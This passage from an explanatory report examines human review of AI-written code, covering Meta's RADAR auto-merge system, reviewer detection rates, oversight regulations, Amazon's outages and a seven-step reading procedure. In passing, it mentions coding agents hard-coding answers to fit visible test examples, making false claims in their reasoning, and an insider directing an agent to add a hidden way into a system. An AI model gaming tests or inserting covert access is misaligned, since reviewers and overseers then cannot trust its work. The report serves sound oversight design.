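Some large companies estimate risk automatically. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes an Uber tool that estimates the impact of each change and draws reviewers' attention to the risky ones. Meta uses a model that predicts which changes will cause a production incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10 percent of changes and catching 60 percent of those that cause incidents. At those rates, a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely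 to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but the model would still miss 40 percent of the changes that cause incidents.

### Releasing low-risk changes without human review

Meta has gone further and lets some changes through without human review. Its system, RADAR, still requires a person to review any change to open-source code or to code covered by financial-reporting rules. It checks other changes with the risk model and then with a language model that reads the change. For a change to skip human review, the language model must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code.

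Changes from Meta's own coding agent must meet further conditions. The agent works from stored prompts, each for one type of task. A prompt qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days. Each prompt also has a daily limit, and approved changes wait for a while before merging so that a person can still reject them.

The results support this approach. By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Its changes had one third the reversal rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Meta needed to reduce the load on its reviewers. Over a year, changes per developer rose 51 percent and the number of lines in each change merged by a person roughly doubled, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Skipping human review of safe changes also leaves a queue in which errors are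 more common, which should help reviewers stay alert.

Those comparisons are less impressive than they look, however. RADAR accepts changes that seem unlikely to fail, so they would probably have failed less often with human review too. Adams and colleagues did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and they acknowledge that other differences could explain the results. They also calculated their rates from all the reviewed changes, including about 200,000 that RADAR did not merge. If every reversal and incident came from the merged changes, their true reversal rate would be just over half that of other changes, and their true incident rate about one thirty-first. That would still be a good record, but a fairer test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers.

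The reversal and incident figures also include only the faults that somebody noticed, so an unnoticed defect could remain in the merged code for years without affecting either figure. Adams and colleagues add that engineers may learn less from one another's changes as automation expands. Their results depend on Meta's extensive testing and staged release, which a smaller company may not have.

The case for skipping prior review is stronger for changes like the one to the shop's help page, because careful reading takes more time than it saves and the change can be reversed quickly. Someone should still regularly read a random sample of the changes released this way, and any serious error in the sample should suspend the exemption for that kind of change. SLSA similarly lets an organisation exempt an automated contributor from two-person review if no single person can alter that contributor.

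### How defects pass through the gates

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. Automated checks stop 60 of the faulty ones. Reviewers then catch 16 of the remaining 40, and the other 24 are released. The reviewers' 40 percent catch rate is in line with experimental evidence on AI-written code.

| | Changes | Faulty | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the automated checks | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
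| When they reach the reviewer | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |
| After review | 924 | 24 | 2.6% |

The table assumes that neither gate stops a sound change. In general:

escaped defects = faulty changes × (1 − share stopped by checks) × (1 − detection rate)

The checks make the reviewer's task harder. They cut the prevalence of errors from 10 percent to about 4 percent, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. They also remove the easiest errors to catch, so the remaining 40 are likely to be subtler than the original 100.

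Automated checks also make a reviewer's rejections less likely to be right. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of the 900 sound changes, or 45. Without the checks, a 40 percent detection rate would give them 40 correct rejections, so 47 percent of all their rejections would be right. With the checks, they would have 16 correct rejections and the same 45 wrong ones, so only 26 percent would be right. Reviewers who learn that about three in four of their rejections were wrong may well become reluctant to object.

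None of this is a reason to weaken the checks. If better tests stopped 80 faulty changes instead of 60, only 20 would reach the reviewers. Even if the reviewers missed all 20, fewer defects would escape than the original 24. But the figure of 24 depends on reviewers catching 40 percent of whatever the checks leave behind. A team that measured its reviewers on a mix of easy and hard errors would probably overestimate how many of the hard ones they catch.

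### The limit on human reading

Bun's translation shows how much faster AI can write code than people can read it. The original program had about 535,000 lines, excluding comments, and Sumner supervised the translation alone in 11 days. Reading that many lines at 400 an hour would take about 1,340 hours, which would occupy about 15 reviewers for eight hours a day over the same 11 days.

The research suggests that 400 lines an hour is generous. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco in 2005 and 2006. Reviewers who went faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour found fewer defects per line, and the article concludes that anyone exceeding 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code. It recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. The study came from the company that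 sold Cisco its review software. It counted only the defects that reviewers found, so the number they missed is unknown.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied programmers who reviewed their own programs, and accounted for differences in ability. Reviewing 200 lines an hour or less was effective, but programmers working at that rate still found only a little more than half of the defects in their code. Fagan's inspection teams covered 150 lines an hour.

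| Reading rate | Original program, 535,000 lines | Merged change, 1,009,272 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| 400 lines an hour | 1,340 hours, 15 reviewers | 2,520 hours, 29 reviewers |
| 200 lines an hour | 2,680 hours, 30 reviewers | 5,050 hours, 57 reviewers |

The right-hand column is closer to what a reviewer would have faced, because the change added just over a million lines. Both columns assume eight hours of reading a day, which is unrealistic given the advice on session length. Full formal inspection would take even longer. The University of Washington's *Inspection rate*, a set of teaching notes, puts a million lines at about 40 person-years. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate the code by hand, so formally inspecting the result could have taken more than ten times as much work as writing it by hand.

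Sumner did not replace all reading. He went through the translation guide and compared much of the new code with the old side by side. But most of the assurance came from other checks:

- The existing test suite contained more than a million assertions, which are individual statements about what the program should do. It was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test the old and new versions in the same way.
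- Two separate copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw the change without the reasoning behind it and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
- A trial run covered 3 of the 1,448 files before the rest began. When an error kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions that produced it instead of repairing each case by hand.
- After the merge came 11 rounds of AI security review, and a program that feeds random input to Bun's parsers to find crashes.

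The new version also had a kind of staged release. It was available as a preview, called a *canary* version, before the official release, and Anthropic began using it in its Claude Code product in June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of Rust files in an installed copy.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced and had fixed them all. Most involved code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check contained a line that updated a list. Zig always runs such a check, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive, which also removed the update. A reviewer comparing the two files line by line could easily have approved the translation because the lines matched. More reading would probably not have been the best use of reviewers' time in this case.

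Bun was an unusually favourable case, though. The old program defined what the new one should do, and years of work had gone into the tests. By the scoring above, it would rate high on harm and reach, but it would also rate as easy to check. A new feature has no earlier version to compare it with, so a team cannot assume that the same approach would work as well there. Sumner also works for Anthropic, whose model did the translation. Nobody knows how many faults remain undiscovered.

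### How much review an agent needs

Reviewers who cannot read everything could use the agent's own confidence to choose what to read, though its usefulness varies a good deal between models. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit cases. Each system read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and reported its confidence. Answers above a chosen confidence level went through automatically, and the rest went to a person.

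The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of answers that go through automatically, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's confidence level using half of the cases, then tested it on the other half. A system passed only if they could be 95 percent confident that its reliability was at least 76 percent.

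GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8 percent and 72.5 percent. Meeting the target required a person to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68 percent of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60 percent for GPT-5.4, compared with 50 percent by chance. The formula implies that about 84 percent of Sonnet 5's automatic answers were right, compared with about 78 percent of GPT-5.4's.

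Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence figures carried little information. The model used only five different values, and no usable cut-off met the target, so a person had to review every case.

The amount of review also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that 90 percent of reviewed cases would end up right. At 80 percent, the share needing review rises to 68.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and 41.6 percent for Sonnet 5. If reviewers did no better than the agent on the cases they received, sending them more would raise costs without improving reliability.

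Chatrath and colleagues' test used medical records, and confidence may sort code changes better or worse. A software team can find out by recording the agent's stated confidence for a few hundred changes and comparing it with the errors found later. The team would have to repeat this after changing the model or the cut-off, because Chatrath and colleagues' test, like a reviewer's approval, applies only to the version that was checked.

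## Choosing the reviewer and giving them power to refuse

Gates and risk tiers determine which changes reach a person. Whether that person catches anything depends partly on who they are and on what happens when they reject a change. The engineer who reviews the shop's reset-link change could let the fault through if they don't know the login system, helped make the change, lack the time to read it, or would be penalized for rejecting it.

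### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to know the particular system, which senior people don't always do. The code looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the database holds old links with no expiry time. The online workers in Beck and colleagues' study likewise missed most of the errors that depended on rules few of them had learned. Teams fail to use this knowledge when they give each review to whoever is free. A common remedy is to list owners for each part of the code and require one of them to approve any high-risk change to it, but the list needs updating when people leave. In the security case, the analyst may know malware well and still not know that the IT department runs an update script on payday. Being able to phone someone in IT could help the analyst more than another year of experience.

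A reviewer may not be independent even when someone else submitted the pull request. Two engineers may approve each other's work quickly as a favour, or the reviewer's own project may be waiting for the change. It can also be hard to find a reviewer who is both independent and knowledgeable, because the person who knows the login code best is often the one who asked for the change. A small team may have to choose an outsider who knows less, give them the written specification, and let them question the author.

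Lack of time is a more predictable problem. At 200 lines an hour, an engineer with one hour a day for reviews can read 200 lines carefully. If colleagues' agents send 1,000 lines a day, the engineer will have to skim or skip the other 800. Performance targets can make this worse, because a reviewer whose manager counts completed reviews does best by approving quickly. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures that could do harm if managers turned them into targets, but also says that such measures have tracked results well so far.

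A reviewer has authority if their rejection stops the release. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight to include the ability to intervene, so someone who can only watch or comment does not qualify. In practice, this authority usually fails under a deadline, or when a junior engineer reviews the work of the person who will decide on their promotion. It helps if reviewers can reject work because they can't tell whether it is right, since the author then has to explain it. A manager who overrules a reviewer should have to sign the release and give a reason.

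An organisation also has to forgive mistaken rejections. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, reviewers working after the automated checks made 16 correct rejections and 45 wrong ones. If a manager complains about the wrong ones, reviewers will probably make fewer correct rejections as well.

### Whether the person who prompted the AI can approve

The engineer who asked for the new reset links might seem well placed to review the code, because they didn't write it and they know better than anyone what it is for. Many teams let the person who requested the code review it, as the figures from Agarwal and colleagues show.

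But an engineer who forgot the old links when writing the request will probably forget them again when reading the code, and also wants the feature finished. The engineer therefore has an author's weaknesses as a reviewer, even if another person or an AI wrote the code.

Another reason to choose a reviewer other than the prompter is *separation of duties*, the principle that no single person controls every step of a sensitive process. For example, an employee who requests a payment cannot also approve it. If the prompter's approval were enough, a dishonest engineer, or a thief with an engineer's password, could tell the agent to add a hidden way into the system and then approve the result. The agent offers little protection because it takes instructions from the same person.

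The prompter should still read the code before asking anyone else to, as a careful author would, but their approval should not count as the independent one. Agents often open pull requests from their own accounts, so a release system that compares only account names would treat the prompter as an independent reviewer. The system therefore needs a record of who instructed the agent. When an agent runs on a schedule without a typed request, the nearest thing to an author is whoever maintains its standing instructions.

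A reviewer can also become an author partway through. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that people involved in reviews of AI-written pull requests are often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code independently. If the second engineer comments, "Treat a missing time as expired", and the agent makes the change, that engineer has instructed the AI that wrote those lines. A human author might have objected that the change would lock out some customers, but an agent may simply comply. This hardly matters for a help page, but a third person should read the new lines if they are in the login code.

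### Who does the work of checking

An agent makes a change easy to produce, but someone still has to work out what it is for, whether it works and who will maintain it. If the submitter hasn't done this, the reviewer has to. Rahman and colleagues call the missing work "reviewability debt". They surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were largely AI-written. Of those surveyed, 78 percent reported that more pull requests needed review since such pull requests became common.

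Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept various AI-written changes that had passed automated checks but came with no further explanation. Passing was often not enough for the respondents, though they did not reject AI-written code on principle.

| Type of change | Likely to accept from a person | Likely to accept from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
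| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The restructuring result makes sense, because it is hard to verify from tests alone that nothing has changed. Nearly everyone wanted an explanation for security-sensitive code, whoever had written it. The differences probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat them as upper limits.

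Many reviewers sort AI-written pull requests before reading them closely. Two-thirds of respondents wanted the tests to pass first, 57 percent wanted a clear description, and 42 percent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague, AI-generated description, which 65 percent selected. About half would put off a very large change that hadn't been split up, and about half would put off a behaviour change without tests. Only 19 percent applied the same entry criteria to everyone's code.

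This triage sends the work back to the person who can do it with the least effort. But a submitter can easily meet some of the criteria without understanding the code, since a language model can write a clear description of faulty code. Understanding is harder to fake in a conversation, and many respondents wanted the submitter to be able to explain the change and take responsibility for it. One said, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output".

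More than a quarter of respondents who gave substantive written answers about communication described reviews of AI-written code as blunter or less like teaching. A beginner who used AI but worked hard to understand the result could lose the mentoring that earlier beginners received. Most respondents preferred some form of special handling to automatically closing a suspect newcomer's pull request.

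Rahman and colleagues relied on what people reported doing, and reviewers who say they demand tests may not always do so in practice. The people most annoyed by AI-written pull requests may also have been the most likely to respond. The survey cannot show whether these entry conditions lead to fewer escaped defects, but the conditions do address the shortage of time and are easy to write into a policy. Rahman and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement.

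### What the rules require

The shop takes card payments, so its payment software falls under PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires an organisation that has software made for its own use to review it for vulnerabilities before release. Automated tools can do the review. If people do it, the reviewer must be someone other than the code's author and must know about code review and secure programming, and management must approve the change. The standard refers to the "originating author" of the code, so people could disagree about whether an engineer who only prompted an agent counts as the author.

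The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks for less. Its Secure Software Development Framework (version 1.1, 2022) is guidance that becomes binding only when a contract or another rule adopts it. Under it, an organisation decides whether to have people review its code, tools analyse it, or both, and then records the problems found. The framework lists peer review and expert reviewers as examples. A company could follow it without any independent person reading the code.

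The EU's AI Act covers the overseer in the most detail, but its oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. An online shop's coding agent would not normally count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that provides a high-risk system to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

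Article 14 generally requires neither an independent reviewer nor approval before an output takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt when the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

The article also names automation bias, and providers are expected to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. A provider can warn overseers about the bias, but their employer decides how many cases they must clear in a given time.

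None of this applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

| | Independent person | Competent person | Record |
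|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Yes, if people do the review | Yes, if people do the review | Yes, of the approval |
| NIST framework 1.1 | No, peer review is an example | Training for the role, but no set qualification | Yes, of the problems found |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for remote biometric identification | Yes, through Article 26 | Yes, under other articles |

None of the three sets a minimum review time, so a company could comply with any of them and still give its reviewers five minutes per change.

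### Senior sign-off at Amazon

Requiring a senior engineer's approval looks like a quick way to get both knowledge and authority. In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company was requiring this. According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), senior vice-president Dave Treadwell had reportedly written that junior and mid-level engineers would need someone more senior to approve their AI-assisted changes.

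Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It says that only one of the outages it reviewed involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

Other reports describe a different rule. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a temporary tightening of reviews for about 335 systems that customers depend on directly, such as ordering and payments. Engineers had to get two people to review their work, according to NDTV, which cited a Business Insider report on internal documents. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule covered every change to those systems, with or without AI. The role of AI remains disputed. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in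 the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that a document prepared for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but that the reference was gone before the meeting. The reset is reasonably well documented, but the claim that AI-assisted changes required senior sign-off is not established.

It is also unclear how much senior sign-off would have helped. In the wiki incident, a senior engineer might have noticed that the advice was out of date, but only if they knew that system. The outage on 5 March, in which 6.3 million orders were reportedly lost, followed a change that went live without the formal documentation and approval process. Another approver would not have stopped it, because people could skip the process, but a release system that blocks unapproved changes might have.

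Senior engineers are also scarce. Suppose eight engineers each submit four changes a day, and two senior colleagues split the reviews. At 20 minutes a change, each reviewer would spend more than five hours a day on reviews and would soon have to either hold up the team or skim. Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts in the months before the outages, which probably didn't make experienced reviewers easier to find.

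Requiring two ordinary reviewers has a clearer potential benefit. If each catches 40 percent of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent. They catch fewer if neither knows about the old links, or if each assumes the other has read the code properly. The reports on Amazon's reset do not include the number of faults the extra reviewer caught.

In an earlier incident at Amazon, in December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their cloud costs failed in one region. The Financial Times linked the failure to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, and lists "mandatory peer review for production access" among its new safeguards. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access by an agent. If the engineer directing the agent counts as its peer, the rule does not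 require anyone else to review the agent's access.

### When oversight only moves the blame

Ben Green objects to human oversight rules in general. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them. As a result, it argued, the policies make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person overseeing the system.

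The shop could easily end up in this position. Its managers adopt the coding agent because a person approves every change, then give that person, the second engineer, forty changes a week on top of other work. When a thief gets into an account through an old reset link, the approval record shows the second engineer's name but not who set the workload.

Green's argument is strongest against rules that assume oversight works once someone has the job title and a stop button. It applies less well to software. Many of the algorithms Green discusses inform decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, and it can be hard to show later that a decision was wrong. Engineers can often show that code is faulty by running it, so they can measure how many faults reviewers miss.

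Green's own proposal depends on such evidence. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to rely on the overseer.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* discusses how compliance with the AI Act's oversight requirements might be proved. A checklist takes little effort but can pass an arrangement that does not work. An experiment takes more, and its result may hold only for the setting tested. At the shop, a checklist would show that the reviewer had taken a course and could click "reject". In an experiment, testers would give the reviewer changes with known faults, at the usual pace and deadlines, and count how many the reviewer caught. Article 14 requires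 that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, which gives a regulator some basis for demanding the experiment, although the article sets no detection rate.

If reviewers do badly in such a test, the shop should stop counting their approval as a safeguard for that kind of change. It could write better tests, keep the agent away from the login code, or find out whether the reviewers need more time. Suppose they catch 30 percent of the faults with 20 minutes per change and 60 percent with an hour. A manager who then allows 20 minutes has accepted the lower rate, and the release record should name both the manager and the reviewer.

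## Reviewing code written by AI

Even a reviewer with enough time, knowledge and authority needs a method for reading the code. Many companies only tell their engineers to take extra care with AI-written code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues point out in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) that such policies don't define "care", so engineers improvise.

### Looking longer at code with an AI label

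Khojah and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, who had seven years' experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, and the researchers had added faults to it, but some passages were labelled as written by a chatbot and shown with the prompt it had supposedly received. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the code.

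Participants' eyes rested longer on labelled passages. The label added about 5 seconds to a six-line passage that usually took 15, and about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, to a complex 25-line passage. It made little difference to passages that were quick to read. The label did not change the length of eye jumps between resting points. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of closer, line-by-line reading, and conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

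The measure behind that conclusion may not capture extra effort, because someone can stop at the same points and think harder at each one. The study also did not score whether participants found the faults, so nobody knows whether the extra seconds helped.

The interviews are more useful here. Twenty of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. Among the 12 who changed their criteria, those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less looked for logic errors.

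### Where checking breaks down

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people detected defects in an AI agent's code. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each worked with a coding agent on six short Python tasks of the kind a gym's booking system might need. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automated checks in two, and had a defect that the checks did not reveal in the other two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They were told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

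The researchers had usable results for 71 of the tasks with silent defects. Participants resolved 28 (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were barely more confident when they succeeded, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the code is correct.

Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

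Resolved tasks took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for unresolved ones. Some of that difference is probably time spent repairing defects after finding them, so making every reviewer spend 11 minutes on a task would not necessarily raise the detection rate.

Few of the failures came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automated checks. Often, though, they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its work. The counts that Dissanayake and colleagues give for each stage imply that the 43 failures broke down like this:

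| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The participant never examined a risk specific to the task | 29 |
| The participant examined a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

About two-thirds of the failures therefore happened before the participant had asked what could go wrong with this particular piece of code.

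The defects also differed greatly in difficulty:

| Task | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that only touch | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops a member's second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Readings out of time order | 4 of 12 |
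| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats capitals as different again when sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The overall 39 percent is an average of rates between 8 and 75 percent, so a different set of six defects could have given a very different figure. Self-described advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the defects, compared with 17 percent for beginners, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

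An experienced team might do better than this young group on code it knows well. It might also do worse, because errors are rarer in a real review queue. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. They had also prompted the agent themselves, so the experiment did not test independent review.

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they resolved 1 of 11. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. They suggest that the failure made participants alert and that a single success was enough to relax them again.

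They call this evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants resolved about 40 percent of silent defects when they met them before the round's visible failure, but only 9 percent when they met them after it. If alertness had simply worn off after the visible failure, the rate should have fallen back only to about 40 percent. Chance may have contributed to the lower rate, and so may fatigue, because the silent defect was always the last task of the round when the visible failure came first.

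Participants improved from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks more often produced evidence of the defect, and they more often understood what they saw. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement, but the results suggest that reviewers gain more from better-targeted checks than from additional ones.

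### A reading procedure

These seven steps are a way to aim the checks:

1. Restate the requirement before looking at the code.
2. Predict where the code could fail.
3. Read the tests as claims that may be wrong.
4. Trace one risky path by hand.
5. Run an input that the author did not choose.
6. Look for what is missing.
7. Decide, and record the reason.

Each step addresses a failure that researchers have either observed or argued exists, but nobody seems to have run a trial of the whole sequence. The sequence suits changes in the medium and high risk tiers. For new wording on a help page, the first and last steps are probably enough.

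**Restating the requirement** guards against adopting the agent's interpretation of the task. The reviewer should work from the original request, because the agent's summary describes what the agent thought it had to do. For the gym's billing code, a reviewer might write, "A member's total is their approved charges minus their refunds. Cancelled charges are not counted." *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined 188 failed attempts by coding agents and traced 127 of them to at least one false claim in the agent's reasoning. Of the false claims that led directly to defects, about a third were about the requirements and 38 percent were about how the existing code worked. Restating the requirement would not catch errors about the existing code.

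Seven of the 32 practitioners in the eye-tracking experiment did something similar with the prompt in the label. They used it as a requirement and moved back and forth between it and the code to see whether the two matched. But a prompt can be wrong or incomplete, as the shop's request for new reset links was.

Next, the reviewer writes down two or three ways the code could go wrong. This guards against the most common failure in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which was checking without a particular risk in mind. *TestJack* (2026), which looks for gaps in the tests used to grade coding agents, offers a good starting list of realistic errors, including missing branches, wrong defaults, mishandled boundaries, answers hard-coded to fit the visible examples, and a change made in only one of several similar places. For billing, the obvious candidates are refunds, cancellations, and a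 member with no charges. It is best to read the agent's explanation and any AI-generated review comments only after this step, since they could narrow the list.

A reviewer should check the agent's tests third, and doubt them as much as the code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions about short Python functions. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. In signal detection theory, these rates give a sensitivity of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3, which means the programmers could barely tell correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards accepting them.

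In the most lopsided case, 90 percent of participants accepted an assertion that would have failed on correct results whenever a shared item appeared twice in the first list. Plain-language explanations did not help overall, and incomplete ones made participants more confident. The assertions came from older models. Newer models may write fewer wrong ones, but that would not make people better at spotting those that remain.

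Judging a test by eye is unreliable, so it helps to ask what faulty code would still pass it. The reviewer can also break a copy of the code on purpose. If no test fails after the reviewer deletes the line that handles refunds, the tests do not check refunds.

Tracing a path through the code by hand guards against a false sense of understanding. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who try to change code they don't understand usually fail, whereas a reviewer can approve a change without ever discovering that they didn't understand it. He cites research in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as a can opener. His essay offers no experiment on code, but tracing is a precaution that takes little effort.

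The reviewer picks the riskiest case from the second step and writes down the values as they change. Suppose a member has an approved charge of 50 and a refund of 20. The total starts at 0 and rises to 50. The code then reaches the refund, treats it like a cancellation and skips it. The total stays at 50 when it should drop to 30.

**Running the code on a new input** can reveal defects that the existing tests miss when those tests share the code's mistaken assumptions. The reviewer should work out the correct output and write it down before running the code, because a mismatch is harder to overlook next to a written prediction. In five of the failed tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants had evidence of the defect on their screens and did not recognise it.

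The choice of input matters a great deal. This table compares correct billing code with two faulty versions. The first has the defect from the experiment, and the second has an invented defect that makes any refund clear the whole total.

| One member's charges | Correct total | Code ignores refunds | Refund clears the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved 50, cancelled 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
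| Approved 50, refunded 50 | 0 | **50** | 0 |
| Approved 50, refunded 20 | 30 | **50** | **0** |

The cancelled charge looks like a sensible thing to test, but it exposes neither defect. An equal refund exposes the first. A partial refund exposes both, so it is the better choice if the reviewer has time for only one. As a Python test, with invented names, it could read:

```python
charges = [
    ("Ana", "approved", 50),
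    ("Ana", "refunded", 20),
]
assert member_totals(charges) == {"Ana": 30}
```

With the defect from the experiment, the function returns 50 for Ana and the test fails.

Missing code is hard to see in a pull request because there is no changed line to look at. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes changes that follow the request, match the local style and pass every test, yet break a rule that nobody has written into the project. An expert in the subject recognises the problem at once, but the agent had no way to look up the rule.

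To find such gaps, the reviewer has to look beyond the change. They can search for other code that does the same job, such as a separate calculation of charges for a monthly statement. They can ask what existing data the new code will have to handle, such as the shop's old reset links. They can also ask who may use the new function and what happens when a service it depends on is down. A colleague from billing or customer support can answer some of these questions better than a more skilled programmer.

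The reviewer should make the decision in a separate, final step, so that approval doesn't automatically follow from finishing the reading. A reasonable rule is to approve only after naming the riskiest case and the result of checking it, as in "Partial refund gives 30, as expected" rather than "looks fine." If the reviewer can't tell whether the code is right, they should send it back and say what evidence they would need to decide. When a case exposes a defect, the team should keep it as a permanent test, together with the rule it protects. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* notes that a rule stated only in conversation cannot prevent the same error next time.

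### What reviewers accept as evidence

Many reviewers say they already hold AI-written code to a standard like this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners, apparently the same ones who took the survey on reviewability debt, matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Respondents chose what most often convinces them they have checked a change enough to approve it, and what they usually do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time.

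| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough to approve** | | |
| Own reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation from the author or prompter | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **When doubt remains** | | |
| Block the change until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
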